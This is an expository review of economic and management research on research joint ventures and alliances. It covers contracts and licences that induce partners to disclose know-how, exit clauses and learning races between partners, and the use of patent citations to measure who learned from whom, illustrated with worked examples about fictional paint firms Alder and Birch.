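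Reports help a funder decide whether to continue a project, but basing pay on them can discourage researchers from sharing good news. *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (Li, 2026) studies a funder and a researcher who may privately see a promising result before the project succeeds. Once the funder knows about the result, it could motivate the researcher with a smaller bonus, so a researcher who foresees this may not report it.

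Li finds that the funder can do no better than to announce a schedule of success bonuses in advance and ignore reports when paying them. The bonus rises during an early research stage, then drops to a low, constant level at which only a researcher with a promising result carries on. The US National Institutes of Health does something similar. It uses annual reports to decide whether a grant should continue, but generally sets the yearly amounts at the start. Li's model has one researcher and no rivals, so it doesn't show when members of a venture should share interim results. Campbell and colleagues' work suggests requiring prompt disclosure when the deadline is very short and a second success would not be worth pursuing. A venture should also require prompt disclosure when members can build on each other's findings, which is probably the more common case.

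Exit terms affect who joins as well as how hard they work. *Breaking Up a Research Consortium* (Niedermayer and Wu, 2013) shows how a fixed end date can keep out a free-rider. Suppose Alder cannot tell whether Birch is committed to the project or mainly wants to use what it learns in its own business. Joining costs a committed partner $2 million, and a finished project is worth $6 million to it. A free-rider spends $5 million to join but would gain $12 million. With no end date, a free-rider would pay any entry fee that a committed partner would pay.

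Now suppose Alder charges a fee of $1 million and sets an end date that gives the project a 50% chance of finishing. Both kinds of partner would just break even. If Alder makes the date slightly earlier and the fee slightly lower, only the committed partner gains by joining. This works because the free-rider loses more from an early end and because joining costs it more. An end date won't keep out a free-rider that can join cheaply.

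If the clause has worked, Alder knows when the date arrives that its partner is committed, so it has good reason to extend the project. But a free-rider that expects an extension will join after all. Niedermayer and Wu find that the threat to break up is credible only if enough free-riders join to make ending the venture worthwhile, or if the firm has a reputation to protect. A company that forms research ventures regularly can build such a reputation by ending them on schedule. Two firms that expect to cooperate only once will find this harder and might do better to focus on a sharing rule.

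## How can partners be induced to reveal what they know?

A member with useful know-how will share it with the venture only if it gains more by sharing than by keeping quiet. Paying for the know-how can encourage sharing, but it can also weaken some member's incentive to work afterwards. Bhattacharya and colleagues designed a licence that avoids this conflict, provided that somebody can tell which member has shared the most. Ventures will often struggle to meet that condition because much know-how is hard to check.

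### A licence that rewards the best-informed firm

In the model, the firms first agree on the licence terms. Each then finds out privately how much it knows, and they all simultaneously choose how much to disclose. A firm can hide knowledge but can't exaggerate it. The model also assumes that the best-informed firm knows everything useful that the others know, so only the others can learn anything.

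The firms then return to their own laboratories, where each decides how hard to work, and nobody else can see that effort. The more a firm knows, the less effort it needs for any given chance of success. Finally, the firms that succeeded decide whether to sell the product. If two of them sell it, they undercut each other until neither makes a profit.

Under the licence, the firm that disclosed the most becomes the leader. It can use whatever it invents and pays nothing. If one other firm succeeds, that firm pays the leader a share of its profit. If several others succeed, one chosen at random sells the product and hands over the whole profit, and the rest may not use their inventions. A second invention of the same product adds nothing, so a firm shouldn't earn anything by making one.

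The licensed firm owes the leader a fee only if it earns the full monopoly profit. The leader therefore stays out of the market, because it would lose the fee by competing.

Suppose the rust-proof primer is worth $100 million to a firm that sells it alone. Alder has a 50% chance of developing it. Birch has a 30% chance, or 50% if Alder shares its file of additives. Without a licence, Alder makes money only if it succeeds and Birch fails. Before research costs, its expected earnings are $35 million if it keeps the file and $25 million if it shares, so it keeps the file.

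Now suppose Birch must pay Alder half the value whenever Birch succeeds, and Alder then stays out of the market. If Alder shares the file, it expects $25 million in fees and $25 million from the cases in which only Alder succeeds. If it doesn't share, it expects $15 million in fees and $35 million from those cases. The total is $50 million either way, so Alder no longer has a reason to hide the file, but it has no reason to share it either.

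Bhattacharya and colleagues give the leader a reason to disclose by tying its fee to what it discloses. The leader's share of the profit equals the chance of success that is efficient for each firm to aim for, given the disclosed knowledge. In the example, Alder's share is 50% if it discloses everything and 30% if it discloses almost nothing, so it would get at most $44 million if it kept the file.

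The same fee gives Birch the right incentive to work. A success by Birch adds value only when Alder fails, which happens half the time, so it is worth $50 million on average, the same amount Birch keeps after paying the fee.

### Adding an entry fee

The venture can also charge Birch an entry fee, which Birch owes to Alder whether or not Birch's research succeeds. If Birch owes $20 million only when Alder has shared, Alder's gain from sharing rises to $70 million, compared with $50 million if it withholds the file under the half-share licence. But Birch is left with $5 million, less than the $15 million it would have had if Alder had shared nothing, so it would rather not see the file. A fee this large works only if Birch has agreed to it beforehand or is barred from doing the research without paying.

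Bhattacharya and colleagues assume that a firm must pay to take part in the research. Their fee is higher still, equal to the whole $25 million that Birch expects to earn. It brings Alder's total to $75 million, the full value of both firms' research. Firms may still accept such terms because they sign before they know which of them will be the leader. If Alder and Birch already knew their chances, a fee of less than $10 million would leave both better off than if Alder shared nothing.

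An entry fee may be impossible because an antitrust authority objects or the firms are short of money. The licence alone guarantees full sharing if each firm's efficient chance of success, even with the least knowledge it could have, is at least one divided by the number of firms, so that the group averages at least one success. The threshold is 50% for two firms and 10% for ten. This condition is stricter than necessary, since the licence works in the example even though Birch starts at 30%.

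The licence can fail when good knowledge is rare and valuable. Suppose an informed firm must spend $100P² million for a chance P of success, and Birch has almost no chance without Alder's help. If Alder shares, each firm aims for a one-in-three chance, and Alder nets about $22 million. If Alder holds back nearly everything, it faces almost no competition, so it aims for a 50% chance and nets $25 million. Charging Birch an entry fee of $11 million, all that it expects to earn, solves the problem because it raises what Alder nets by sharing to $33 million.

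The licence can lead to too much sharing. In an example from Bhattacharya and colleagues, sharing raises the weaker firm's chance of success from 50% to 57%. But the stronger firm has less reason to try once its partner is more likely to succeed, so its own chance falls from 67% to 57%. The stronger firm still chooses to share, even though the total gain falls slightly.

### When every member knows something useful

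A single leader makes little sense when a battery maker and a car maker each have half the answer. d'Aspremont and colleagues let every member's knowledge make everyone's research cheaper. They prove that some contract still leads all members to disclose everything and then work efficiently, while paying out exactly what the research earns. The theorem assumes that:

- Members care only about their average profit. Their costs rise with effort and fall with knowledge, and whatever one member discloses adds to what the others know.
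- Each member's research succeeds or fails independently, and everyone can see who succeeded. One success earns the full value, and further successes add nothing.
- Costs are regular enough that all members who should do research should aim for the same chance of success.
- A member's own knowledge tells it nothing about what the others know.

Like Wu's rule for sharing credit, such a contract escapes Holmstrom's theorem because the members can see who succeeded.

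The assumption about what members believe is doubtful for firms in the same field. If Alder found two promising additives among forty, it will probably suspect that Birch, which tests similar chemicals, has found some too. The proof also shows only that suitable payments exist. d'Aspremont and colleagues leave calculating them as an open problem, so a venture's lawyers have no formula to write into a contract.

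Members must also commit to the contract before they know what their own files contain. Suppose Alder would gain $6 million from the contract if its files turned out to be poor and lose $2 million if they turned out to be rich, with equal chances. Before looking, Alder expects to gain $2 million and signs. If it looked first and found rich files, it would refuse, and Birch would come to expect poor files from anyone still willing to sign. This problem disappears when one member knows everything the others know. That member can collect the whole gain, and the others still won't lose by taking part.

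Firms usually look for partners because of what those partners already know, so they rarely sign an agreement without knowing who has the best knowledge. The theorem is more useful for findings made during the venture, since members can agree on how to share them before anyone knows who will have the best ones.

### Which firms come forward

Rosenkranz (2001), in *To Reveal or Not to Reveal*, studies firms that already know what know-how they have. The firms signal their willingness to cooperate by revealing part of it, then bid against each other for a contract. Refusing to cooperate is always an equilibrium, but cooperation is also possible if spillovers are low enough. With intermediate spillovers, there is an equilibrium in which only the firms with little know-how cooperate, so a venture could end up with the members that have the least to teach. Rosenkranz found similar results in an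 earlier version about research joint ventures whose members compete for a patent.

When partners might either cooperate or stay silent, one of them might bring about cooperation by committing first to disclose its know-how. Sandonis (2003), in *Unilateral commitments to disclose know-how in research joint ventures*, builds on Perez-Castrillo and Sandonis (1997), *Disclosure of know-how in research joint ventures*, and finds that such a commitment leads the others to cooperate only if the partners' technologies are complementary, the innovation is of intermediate value, and the partners are not too good at absorbing what they are shown. A partner that learns very quickly can presumably take the know-how and do without the rest of the venture.

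### Threatening a partner that keeps quiet

Partners may notice that a firm is withholding knowledge even if they couldn't prove it in court. *Intellectual Property Disclosure as 'Threat'* (Baker, Lee and Mezzetti, 2008) shows how an injured partner could then punish the withholding firm by licensing the knowledge the partner holds to outsiders, who use it to compete with that firm. The partner can license the same knowledge repeatedly until one of the outsiders develops a product.

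In one model, two firms, Alder and Birch, share what they know and then each take one of two markets. Without outsiders, Alder can punish Birch only by entering Birch's market, and for that it needs its own product. Sharing is therefore stable only when it adds little to each firm's chance of developing a product. Suppose a market is worth $10 million a year to a sole seller and $3 million to each of two competitors. If shared knowledge gives each firm an 80% chance of developing each product, sharing is stable only if each firm would have at least a 65% chance alone. If shared knowledge gives a 50% chance, each firm would need at least 46% alone.

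Outsiders make punishment possible even when Alder has no product for Birch's market. The firms must care somewhat more about future profits, because the outsiders may fail too. With five outsiders who each have a 30% chance of success, the firms must value a dollar of next year's profit at at least 52 cents, compared with 43 cents when Alder can enter the market itself.

The threat is weaker when outsiders would struggle to use the know-how, which is likely if much of it is unwritten. It doesn't work if Birch has a file that Alder never hears about. The threat also helps firms divide markets, which usually harms customers. In the model, the firms share knowledge only as part of such a division. Baker and colleagues point out that firms with complementary products, such as disc players and discs, don't need a threat, because each gains when the other succeeds.

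### As the product gets closer to market

Firms may be willing to share early in a project and unwilling later. *Optimal Sharing Strategies in Dynamic Games of Research and Development* (Erkal and Minehart, 2008) models two rivals that must complete the same series of equally difficult steps. Each can see the other's progress. The firm that is ahead can sell a completed step to the other under an enforceable contract. The firms trade whenever a sale raises their combined profit.

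Suppose research costs a firm $1 million a month, a sole seller earns $10 million a month, and two competing sellers earn $4 million each. One firm, Alder, has finished its research, and another, Birch, has one step left. While Birch works on that step, the two firms together make $9 million a month. If Alder sells Birch the step, they will make $8 million, so they don't trade.

The calculation is different when Alder has finished the first of two steps and Birch has finished none. If Alder sells Birch that step, Birch may finish first, so the two firms can expect one of them to start earning $10 million sooner. In this example, that gain outweighs the risk of earlier competition, so they trade. More generally, in the two- and three-step versions of the model, firms that have stopped sharing don't start again if the firm that is behind never quits.

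Erkal and Minehart note that this fits evidence from electronics and telecommunications equipment, where Oxley and Sampson found in 2004 that direct competitors tended to leave manufacturing and marketing out of their research alliances. But firms might also leave these activities out because they fear spillovers or trouble with antitrust authorities.

The pattern can reverse when competition is so intense that a firm far behind would give up. Alder may then keep its first step to itself in the hope of getting two steps ahead and driving Birch out. If Birch catches up instead, the two firms may share the next step. Stronger patents can either encourage or discourage sharing. They make it more expensive for Birch to work around Alder's invention, so the firms save more by sharing, but they may also make Birch quit, which gives Alder a reason to withhold what it knows. A government that wants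 more sharing may therefore need to encourage it late in industries where several firms can survive, and early in those where the winner takes everything.

### When a firm's own researchers keep quiet

Owners considering a venture often ask their researchers whether the two teams would work well together. The researchers may be the only people who know, but their answer also affects their pay. *Due diligence, research joint ventures, and incentives to innovate* (Fabrizi and Lippert, 2011) shows that researchers may hide good or bad news about synergies, depending on how valuable the market is.

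In a valuable market, two separate firms both push their researchers hard, and if both succeed they have to compete. Owners may prefer a joint venture in which everyone works a little less. Researchers would earn smaller bonuses there, so they may hide evidence that the teams would combine well. In a less valuable market, researchers may want a joint venture when the owners don't. Owners of a joint project can see whether it succeeded but not who deserves the credit, so they have to pay more to motivate each researcher. To get this extra pay, researchers may hide evidence that the teams would combine badly.

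Owners can change the bonuses to get researchers to report honestly. In the valuable market, they lower the bonus for a separate project if the researchers report nothing, and raise the bonus in a joint venture if someone reports good news. In the less valuable market, they raise the bonus for a separate project and lower the bonus in a joint venture that goes ahead without a report and turns out to have weak synergies. Each change also affects how hard the researchers work. Sometimes honest reporting costs the owners so much that they do better to let the researchers keep quiet.

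### Know-how that nobody can check

The licence needs an impartial overseer to certify who has disclosed the most. Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest a government official with advanced research skills, and mention that engineers from Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry helped run the country's Very Large Scale Integration consortium day to day. Such an official could check Alder's file of test results, but would find it much harder to assess the technician's trick of warming the resin. To tell that the trick was missing, the overseer would need to know nearly as much as the technician.

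If nobody can check know-how, firms can exaggerate as well as conceal. Alder could send two hundred useless pages and claim a leader's reward.

Paying for results avoids some of these arguments. In the example of the primer worth $100 million, suppose Birch must pay Alder 70% of the value of any success, whatever Alder has disclosed. Alder expects $60 million if it shares and $56 million if it doesn't, so it has a reason to share even if nobody checks. But Birch keeps only $30 million from a success that is worth $50 million on average to the two firms together, so it will work too little.

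A similar trade-off arises when firms have no cash and must pay for disclosure out of the profits from the innovation. In *Sharing Productive Knowledge in Internally Financed R&D Contests*, Bhattacharya, Glazer and Sappington (1990) find that when such firms can't achieve both full sharing and efficient effort, the best scheme always induces full sharing and leaves effort inefficient.

Some firms seem reluctant to divide profits. Adams and Link (2017) studied ventures that received support from the US Advanced Technology Program. The partners did research together but brought any products to market separately, to avoid splitting the revenue. A licence that pays one firm to stay out of the market requires such a split. Ventures without government support may behave differently.

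Ownership may help where payments don't. *Know-how disclosure and incomplete contracts* finds that joint ownership with a veto for each partner is best when contracts have gaps and the partners choose how much to disclose. Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest two other rewards that future work could study. A member that reveals its knowledge could earn the right to choose a direction for the venture's later research, and members that expect to keep working together may share now in the hope of getting something in return. Partners could base either reward on what they observe themselves, even if they couldn't prove it in court.

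## When does a partner learn what it came for and stop contributing?

A partner is likely to stop contributing once it has mastered the skill it wanted, if the remaining joint work would not cover its costs. Firms absorb many skills slowly, by working next to a partner for months or years, and one may finish learning well before the other. In the disclosure models in the previous section, by contrast, a firm can hand over know-how all at once, like a file of test results.

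Most research on this question covers alliances, meaning any lasting cooperation between separate firms. These include research joint ventures, but also shared factories and agreements to sell each other's products.

### How learning changes the balance of power

Hamel (1991), in *Competition for competence and interpartner learning within international strategic alliances*, studied nine alliances in detail and found that some partners learned much more than others. How much a firm learned depended on how determined it was to learn, how open its partner was, and how well its staff could absorb what they saw.

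Bargaining power shifted toward the partner that learned more. Suppose Alder makes a good resin and Birch knows how to cure it. Once Alder's chemists can cure the resin themselves, Birch must accept a smaller share of the profits or risk losing Alder as a partner. The nine cases illustrate how this happens, but they don't establish how often it does.

General Motors and Toyota both faced this risk at NUMMI, their joint car plant in the United States. According to *Learning and Protection of Proprietary Assets in Strategic Alliances* (Kale, Singh and Perlmutter, 2000), General Motors wanted to learn how Toyota managed manufacturing, and Toyota wanted to learn how to run an American plant. Toyota also wanted to protect its skill in designing small cars and managing suppliers, and General Motors wanted to protect its skill in managing dealerships.

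### Private and common benefits

Khanna, Gulati and Nohria (1998), in *The dynamics of learning alliances*, divide a partner's gains into common and private benefits. Common benefits come from the joint work and last only while the alliance continues, while private benefits come from applying what the firm has learned to its separate business. They argue that partners compete most when private benefits are large relative to common ones.

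That ratio depends partly on relative scope, the share of a firm's business that the alliance covers. If Birch sells only bridge paint, an alliance to develop bridge primer covers its whole business. If Alder also sells paint for ships and cars, it can use Birch's curing technique in two markets outside the alliance. Alder therefore has more to gain privately, even if both firms learn the same things.

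Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, each spend $12 million a year to take part in a venture, and each gets a common benefit of $10 million a year while both stay. Each firm also earns a one-time gain of $30 million when it masters the other's skill, which takes Alder two years and Birch four.

Not counting the value of what it learns, each firm loses $2 million a year. Alder therefore leaves after two years with a net gain of $26 million. By then, Birch has lost $4 million and is only halfway to mastering Alder's skill.

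If the common benefit is $15 million a year instead, each firm makes $3 million a year from the joint work even when it has nothing left to learn, so neither wants to leave. After four years, each is $42 million ahead.

This example also shows why partners race to learn. With the lower common benefit, Birch would be $30 million better off if it learned in two years instead of four. It would sacrifice almost that much to catch up, perhaps by having its chemists spend less time on the primer and more time watching Alder's chemists. Birch will master the skill anyway if the common benefit is higher, so learning faster would only bring the gain forward.

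In this example, Alder would leave only if the common benefit no longer covered its costs, even if the private benefit were $300 million. A high private benefit matters more when firms decide whether to join, because it attracts them to joint projects that they have no other reason to continue. It also affects the decision to leave if a firm can use its new skill only by leaving, for example because the agreement bars it from competing with the alliance.

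If Birch foresees that Alder will leave, it won't join, and Alder will lose its $26 million. Both would do better if Alder could commit to staying for four years, since each would then gain $22 million. Alder saves only $4 million by leaving early, so an exit fee of $5 million would keep it in. But Alder could avoid the fee by staying in name and replacing its best chemists with weaker ones, which Birch would struggle to prove.

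### How an alliance winds down

In *Common and Private Goals in Learning Alliances*, Kapmeier (2005) uses a simulation based on earlier research to trace what happens after one partner has learned enough. That partner's scientists become less open. Their colleagues from the other firm quickly notice and hold back too. Managers then lose trust and start withdrawing people.

Kapmeier cites a real alliance between an American and an Indian firm. The Indian firm withdrew a considerable part of its resources, the American firm withdrew a similar amount, and the alliance ended shortly afterwards.

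However, a partner can withdraw scientists for reasons other than having finished a private plan. In one run of the simulation, the two firms want only to produce 15 patents each. They start moving scientists to other projects at around week 17, with about 60% of the work done, and still reach their goal by about week 30. Birch would learn more by checking whether Alder's remaining chemists still answer questions than by counting how many have left.

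### What happens in alliances between competitors

Dussauge, Garrette and Mitchell (2000), in *Learning from competing partners*, looked for signs of learning in the outcomes of alliances between competitors. They compared link alliances, in which partners contribute different capabilities, with scale alliances, in which they contribute similar ones. A firm should have more to learn in a link alliance.

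Link alliances were more likely than scale alliances to be taken over by one partner or reorganised, while scale alliances were more likely to continue without material changes. The two types were equally likely to shut down, and did so at similar ages.

If fast learners usually walked out, link alliances should have closed more often or sooner. The results better fit Hamel's account of bargaining power, in which one firm learns more than the other, then demands new terms or buys it out. But this study infers learning from the outcome, and partners may reorganise an alliance for many other reasons. Patents measure learning more directly, though still imperfectly.

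In *Asymmetric performance*, the same researchers examined 135 alliances between competing car makers from 1966 to 1995. Link alliances changed the partners' relative market shares more than scale alliances did, as one would expect if one partner often learned more than the other.

Partners in research ventures may be less likely than those in other alliances to learn what they came for and stop contributing. In *Alliances With Competitors*, Garrette, Dussauge and Mitchell find that firms contributing research and production resources tend to form scale alliances, while those contributing marketing resources tend to form link alliances. Two paint makers with similar laboratories can still free-ride on each other's effort, but they have less to learn from each other than a paint maker and a distributor do.

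Investors seem to expect private benefits to be unequal. Kumar, in *Differential Gains Between Partners in Joint Ventures*, studied partners' wealth gains when they announced 344 joint ventures. The partner with less valuable resources tended to gain more, especially if it had greater bargaining power and was better at absorbing knowledge. This fits the idea that this partner has more to learn. But the gains reflect what investors expected before either firm had learned anything from the venture.

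### Do most partners want to race?

Some Western writers warned that Japanese firms used joint ventures as Trojan horses, to take their partners' knowledge and leave. Hennart, Roehl and Zietlow (1999), in *'Trojan horse' or 'Workhorse'?*, tracked Japanese firms' joint ventures in the United States and found that the Japanese partners did not do this.

Ishii and Hennart (2009), in *Do Japanese investors use their joint ventures with European partners in Europe*, ran a similar test on every two-partner Japanese–European venture manufacturing in Europe in 1987. If a firm came to steal knowledge, it should dissolve the venture once it had succeeded, but if it wanted to combine different strengths, it should keep the venture going. They followed the ventures until 1996, counted how many fitted each prediction, and found that the combining-strengths theory fitted better. Ishii and Hennart (2010),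 in *Comparative evolution of Japanese–European joint ventures in Japan and Europe*, reached the same conclusion when they included ventures in Japan.

The test could overstate support for the theft theory, because ventures that closed for unrelated reasons could look like evidence of theft. But it would miss a partner that learned what it wanted and then stayed while contributing less. Hamel also warned that how long an alliance lasts is a poor measure of its success. A venture may survive because one partner can no longer manage alone.

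Zeng and Hennart (2002), in *From learning races to cooperative specialization*, offer another view of alliances, in which each partner does what it does best and relies on the other for the rest. Grant and Baden‐Fuller (2004), in *A Knowledge Accessing Theory of Strategic Alliances*, similarly argue that the main advantage of an alliance is access to a partner's knowledge without having to acquire it. For example, a car maker can use its partner's batteries without learning how to make them.

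This seems to conflict with the finding that link alliances change hands more often, since those are the alliances in which partners bring different skills. Whether a firm keeps its partner probably depends on how hard the partner's skill is to copy. A car maker that would need ten years and a chemical plant to match its partner's batteries will keep the partner, but it may not if it only needs to learn a way of cooling them.

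Inkpen raised a further objection, calling the idea of a learning race "largely unrealistic" because a firm that expects to lose has no reason to enter. In the example above, Birch would refuse to join if it knew how fast Alder could learn, but it may not know this, just as it may not know how good Alder's chemists are.

Inkpen (2000) also wrote in *A note on the dynamics of learning alliances* that the simple economics behind Khanna and colleagues' framework left it somewhat disconnected from how firms manage alliances. Khanna, Gulati and Nohria (2000) replied in *The economic modeling of strategy process* that simple models and close study of real firms complement each other.

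### Why a fast learner may hold back

*Knowledge sharing in alliances and alliance portfolios* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2020) tries to explain why few firms seem to race to learn from their partners. In its model, partners race under some conditions, but under others the faster learner deliberately learns less.

Suppose Alder and Birch can develop a primer worth $100 million if each first spends $10 million on sharing knowledge. After that, either could leave and use what it learned. If they stay together, each gets what it could have earned by leaving, plus half of the extra value from staying.

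Suppose Alder could leave the venture with $90 million and Birch with nothing. Staying together adds only $10 million, which they split evenly, so Birch gets $5 million. That doesn't cover its costs, so Birch refuses to share and there is no primer.

Now suppose Alder limits what it learns, so that it would get only $60 million if it left. Staying together adds $40 million. Birch gets $20 million and is $10 million ahead after its costs, so it shares. Alder ends up $70 million ahead instead of with nothing.

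Alder won't always need to hold back. If it could earn only $70 million by leaving after learning everything it could, Birch would still gain $5 million and agree to share. Alder would then gain $75 million by learning as much as possible. More generally, the firms share only if the primer's value, minus the $20 million they spend on sharing, is at least as large as the difference between what the two firms could earn by leaving.

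Alder's restraint works only if Birch can see it and Alder can't easily reverse it. Arora and colleagues give the example of Cisco, whose head of alliances recommended limiting some partner information to certain employees and keeping it from groups working on similar technology. Cisco could remove these barriers if an alliance broke down, but it would need time to use the information, giving the former partner a head start.

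Toyota separates the consultants who help its suppliers improve from the department that negotiates prices with them. Suppliers can then show the consultants how their factories work without expecting Toyota to demand a discount afterwards.

### How the slower learner can protect itself

A firm can protect its know-how by keeping its staff apart from its partner's. Arora and colleagues describe how Nypro worked with Vistakon, a division of Johnson & Johnson, on moulds for disposable contact lenses. Nypro's senior managers opposed attempts to integrate the two engineering teams more fully. They feared that Vistakon's engineers might take trade secrets to Nypro's competitors, or that Vistakon might develop an alternative technology or bargain harder over future contracts. The alliance continued, but the engineers had less chance to solve problems together.

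Partners can also limit what the alliance covers, sometimes instead of owning it jointly. SEMATECH, for example, moved away from developing a complete production process because its members didn't want to share sensitive manufacturing knowledge.

Narrowing an alliance gives each partner less to learn but can also give them less reason to stay. *The Scope of Alliances* (Khanna, 1998) shows that an alliance's scope affects both private and common benefits. Suppose a narrower project reduces the common benefit in the earlier example from $15 million to $10 million a year, but reduces the cost only from $12 million to $11 million. Alder would have stayed in the broader alliance, but it will leave this one as soon as it has learned what it wants.

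Birch could instead teach Alder its technique in stages. If it teaches a quarter of the technique each year, and each quarter is worth $7.5 million, Alder gains $5.5 million a year after its loss on the joint work. Alder then has a reason to stay for all four years, and by then Birch will also have learned what it came for. But this works only if each part is useful by itself and Alder's chemists can't work out the rest early, which an observant chemist who shares a bench with Birch's staff may do in only a few weeks.

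Some firms appoint gatekeepers, who control what knowledge their staff pass on. In Kapmeier's simulation, gatekeepers stop knowledge from reaching parts of a partner's business outside the alliance. This removes much of the temptation to learn and leave, but also much of the reason to join. In the example with a common benefit of $10 million, both firms would lose $2 million a year with perfect gatekeepers, so neither would take part. Gatekeepers are most useful when the joint project is worthwhile without any private benefit.

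Partners may also keep sharing because each expects to learn more from the other. *The Interorganizational Learning Dilemma* (1998) explains that a partner that shares openly risks being exploited, but if both race to learn more than the other, they learn less together. For example, Alder might answer Birch's questions this month on the understanding that Birch will answer Alder's next month.

A survey by Kale and colleagues suggests that companies can be open with a partner and still protect their own know-how. They sent questionnaires to 592 US-based companies, asking each about one alliance of its choice, and received 212 complete replies. Managers who reported more trust, respect and friendship between the partners also reported learning more (a correlation of 0.68) and protecting their own know-how better (0.45).

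However, each reply came from only one side of an alliance. A company that had outlearned its partner could also report learning a lot and giving little away, and its partner might have described the friendship differently.

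## Can patent citations show who learned from whom?

If a firm learns something useful from its partner, its later patents may build on the partner's inventions and cite them. Researchers therefore compare how often partners cite each other before and after an alliance. A rise suggests learning, but it can have other causes, and it doesn't show whether either partner held back effort or people.

### Counting citations

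A patent lists the earlier patents it builds on. In the United States, the applicant usually supplies a list, and the examiner who assesses the application adds to it. The patents sampled in *Strategic Alliances and Interfirm Knowledge Transfer* (Mowery, Oxley and Silverman, 1996) contained about ten citations on average.

Mowery and colleagues measure learning with a cross-citation rate. For Birch's citations of Alder, it is:

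citations in Birch's patents to Alder's patents / all citations in Birch's patents

Suppose Birch's patents made 200 citations in the five years before its alliance with Alder, including 2 to Alder's patents, and 300 in the five years after, including 12 to Alder's. The share of citations going to Alder's patents rose from 1% to 4%. Using a share instead of a count avoids mistaking an increase in Birch's patenting for learning from Alder.

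Some of this rise might have happened anyway. Cedar and Elm, two other paint companies, never formed an alliance, but Cedar's rate of citing Elm rose from 1% to 3% over the same years because the whole industry was moving to water-based primers. If Birch would have followed the same trend without the alliance, the alliance accounts for only 1 percentage point of Birch's 3-point rise.

Each firm has its own rate. If Alder's rate of citing Birch stayed at 2% throughout, Birch probably learned more than Alder did.

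### Partners that grow less alike

Mowery and colleagues applied this measure to 792 two-partner alliances formed in 1985 and 1986, each with at least one American firm. They compared the patents the firms obtained between 1979 and 1984 with those from 1987 to 1994. As a control group, they randomly paired firms from the same sample, dropped pairs known to have allied, and kept 858 pairs.

On average, the allied pairs did not increase their citations to each other significantly more than the unallied pairs. For two American firms in different lines of business, the estimated rise in the combined rate at which they cited each other was 0.36 percentage points without an alliance and 0.42 with one. But alliances were associated with larger changes in one direction or the other. The average size of the change, whether a rise or a fall, was 0.36 points without an alliance and 0.98 with one.

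Mowery and colleagues conclude that some alliances bring the partners' technologies closer while others let the partners specialise in different work, so these effects offset each other in the average. The combined rate rose in 191 of the 792 alliances and fell or stayed the same in the other 601. The published averages imply that the total fall was a little over half the total rise.

Part of this pattern may be arithmetic. Mowery and colleagues found that firms tend to choose partners they already cite, so citation rates between allied firms have further to fall, whereas a rate that starts at zero can only stay there or rise. Rates also vary widely when firms have few patents. A firm whose patents make two citations, one of them to its partner, has a rate of 50%, which drops to zero if its next patent cites someone else. That drop would equal the largest in the sample, which was 50 percentage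 points.

Among the 191 alliances with a rising rate, equity joint ventures (separate companies jointly owned by the partners) had larger rises than contractual alliances. Restricting the comparison to these alliances could distort it, but Mowery and colleagues also found the equity effect across all 792 alliances. The effect was too small to distinguish from zero in a smaller analysis that also accounted for the firms' sales and research spending. Among the contractual alliances, licences and other one-way deals had smaller rises than agreements to exchange or jointly develop technology.

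Patent citations between partners rose less when the partners were in the same line of business, perhaps because rivals are more guarded or have less to teach each other.

Firms learned more from partners they had already cited often. This fits the idea that a firm needs some related knowledge before it can absorb more. *Strategic alliances and knowledge* (2014) also finds more learning where partners' technologies overlapped at the start. In that study, learning increases with the length of an alliance and then declines. A partner might lose interest once it has learned what it wanted, as in the previous section, or both partners might run out of things to teach.

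Japanese firms did not learn significantly more than other foreign firms, and their estimated learning was slightly lower. This agrees with the studies of Japanese joint ventures that found little sign of Trojan horses.

In 2006, Gomes-Casseres, Hagedoorn and Jaffe used patent citations to find more evidence of learning. Knowledge flowed more between allied firms than between unallied firms, but less than between units of the same firm.

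Some of the second gap would remain even if allies withheld no knowledge from each other. Units of one firm share staff and managers, and their patent lawyers know the firm's own patents best.

The same study found that allies in similar businesses shared more knowledge, which seems to contradict Mowery and colleagues. Both findings may be true, because firms in the same business have more reason to cite each other at any time, while Mowery and colleagues measured how much partners' citations of each other increased.

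### Leakage outside the project

A firm may be happy for its partner to learn what the project needs but not much else. *Alliance Structure and the Scope of Knowledge Transfer* (Oxley and Wada, 2009) uses filings with the Japanese government to study agreements between American and Japanese firms and separate these two kinds of learning.

Giura (2023), in *The Impact of Network Centrality on Related and Unrelated Knowledge Transfers*, explains how Oxley and Wada use patent citations to distinguish intended knowledge transfer from leakage. Suppose Alder licenses its patents on curing resin to Birch. If Birch then cites more of Alder's patents in the same technology classes, Oxley and Wada count the increase as intended transfer, but if Birch also starts citing Alder's patents on spray nozzles, they count those citations as leakage.

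Equity joint ventures had more transfer related to the project and significantly less leakage than bare licences, which involve no jointly owned company. The Japanese firms in joint ventures also built the related technology into their own inventions sooner. Oxley and Wada suggest that a joint venture's administrative controls help to contain leakage. If joint ventures only brought engineers into closer contact, leakage should increase along with intended transfer.

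Giura's own results don't show the same pattern. In 613 research alliances between American firms, joint ventures had no statistically clear effect on intended transfer or leakage, though the estimates pointed towards less intended transfer and more leakage. In a separate analysis of the partner with fewer connections to other firms, joint ventures had significantly more leakage.

Giura's result is weak evidence against Oxley and Wada, because only about 6% of the alliances in the sample were joint ventures and the study was mainly about something else. Giura also compares joint ventures with research contracts, under which the firms may work together closely, while Oxley and Wada compare them with licences. A firm can take out a bare licence without ever meeting the other firm's engineers. Oxley and Wada's finding is therefore better evidence about joint ventures and licences than about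 the choice between a jointly owned laboratory and a detailed research contract.

### Who added the citation?

Birch's patents may cite Alder patents that nobody at Birch has read, because patent examiners also add citations. Alcácer and Gittelman (2006), in *Patent Citations as a Measure of Knowledge Flows*, found that examiners insert two-thirds of the citations on the average US patent, and all of the citations on 40% of patents.

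Citations added by patent examiners could make it look as if the partners in an alliance learned more from each other than they did. If Alder and Birch both start working on primers, an examiner who sees Birch's application may add Alder's primer patents because they cover the same subject. Birch's cross-citation rate then rises even if the firms learned nothing from each other. Alcácer and Gittelman warn that studies that mix examiners' citations with applicants' may give biased results or overstate their statistical significance.

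However, an examiner's citation doesn't prove that the applicant was unaware of the earlier patent. Giura sees the examiner's check as an advantage, since it can turn up patents that an applicant has concealed. If Birch copied Alder's idea and left Alder's patent off the list, the citation added by the examiner might be the only evidence of the copying.

The obvious remedy is to count only the applicant's own citations. The US patent office has reported these separately only since 2001, so Mowery and colleagues, who studied patents up to 1994, could not do this. In *Applicant and examiner citations in U.S. patents*, Alcácer, Gittelman and Sampat (2009) used the new records to study all US patents granted from 2001 to 2003.

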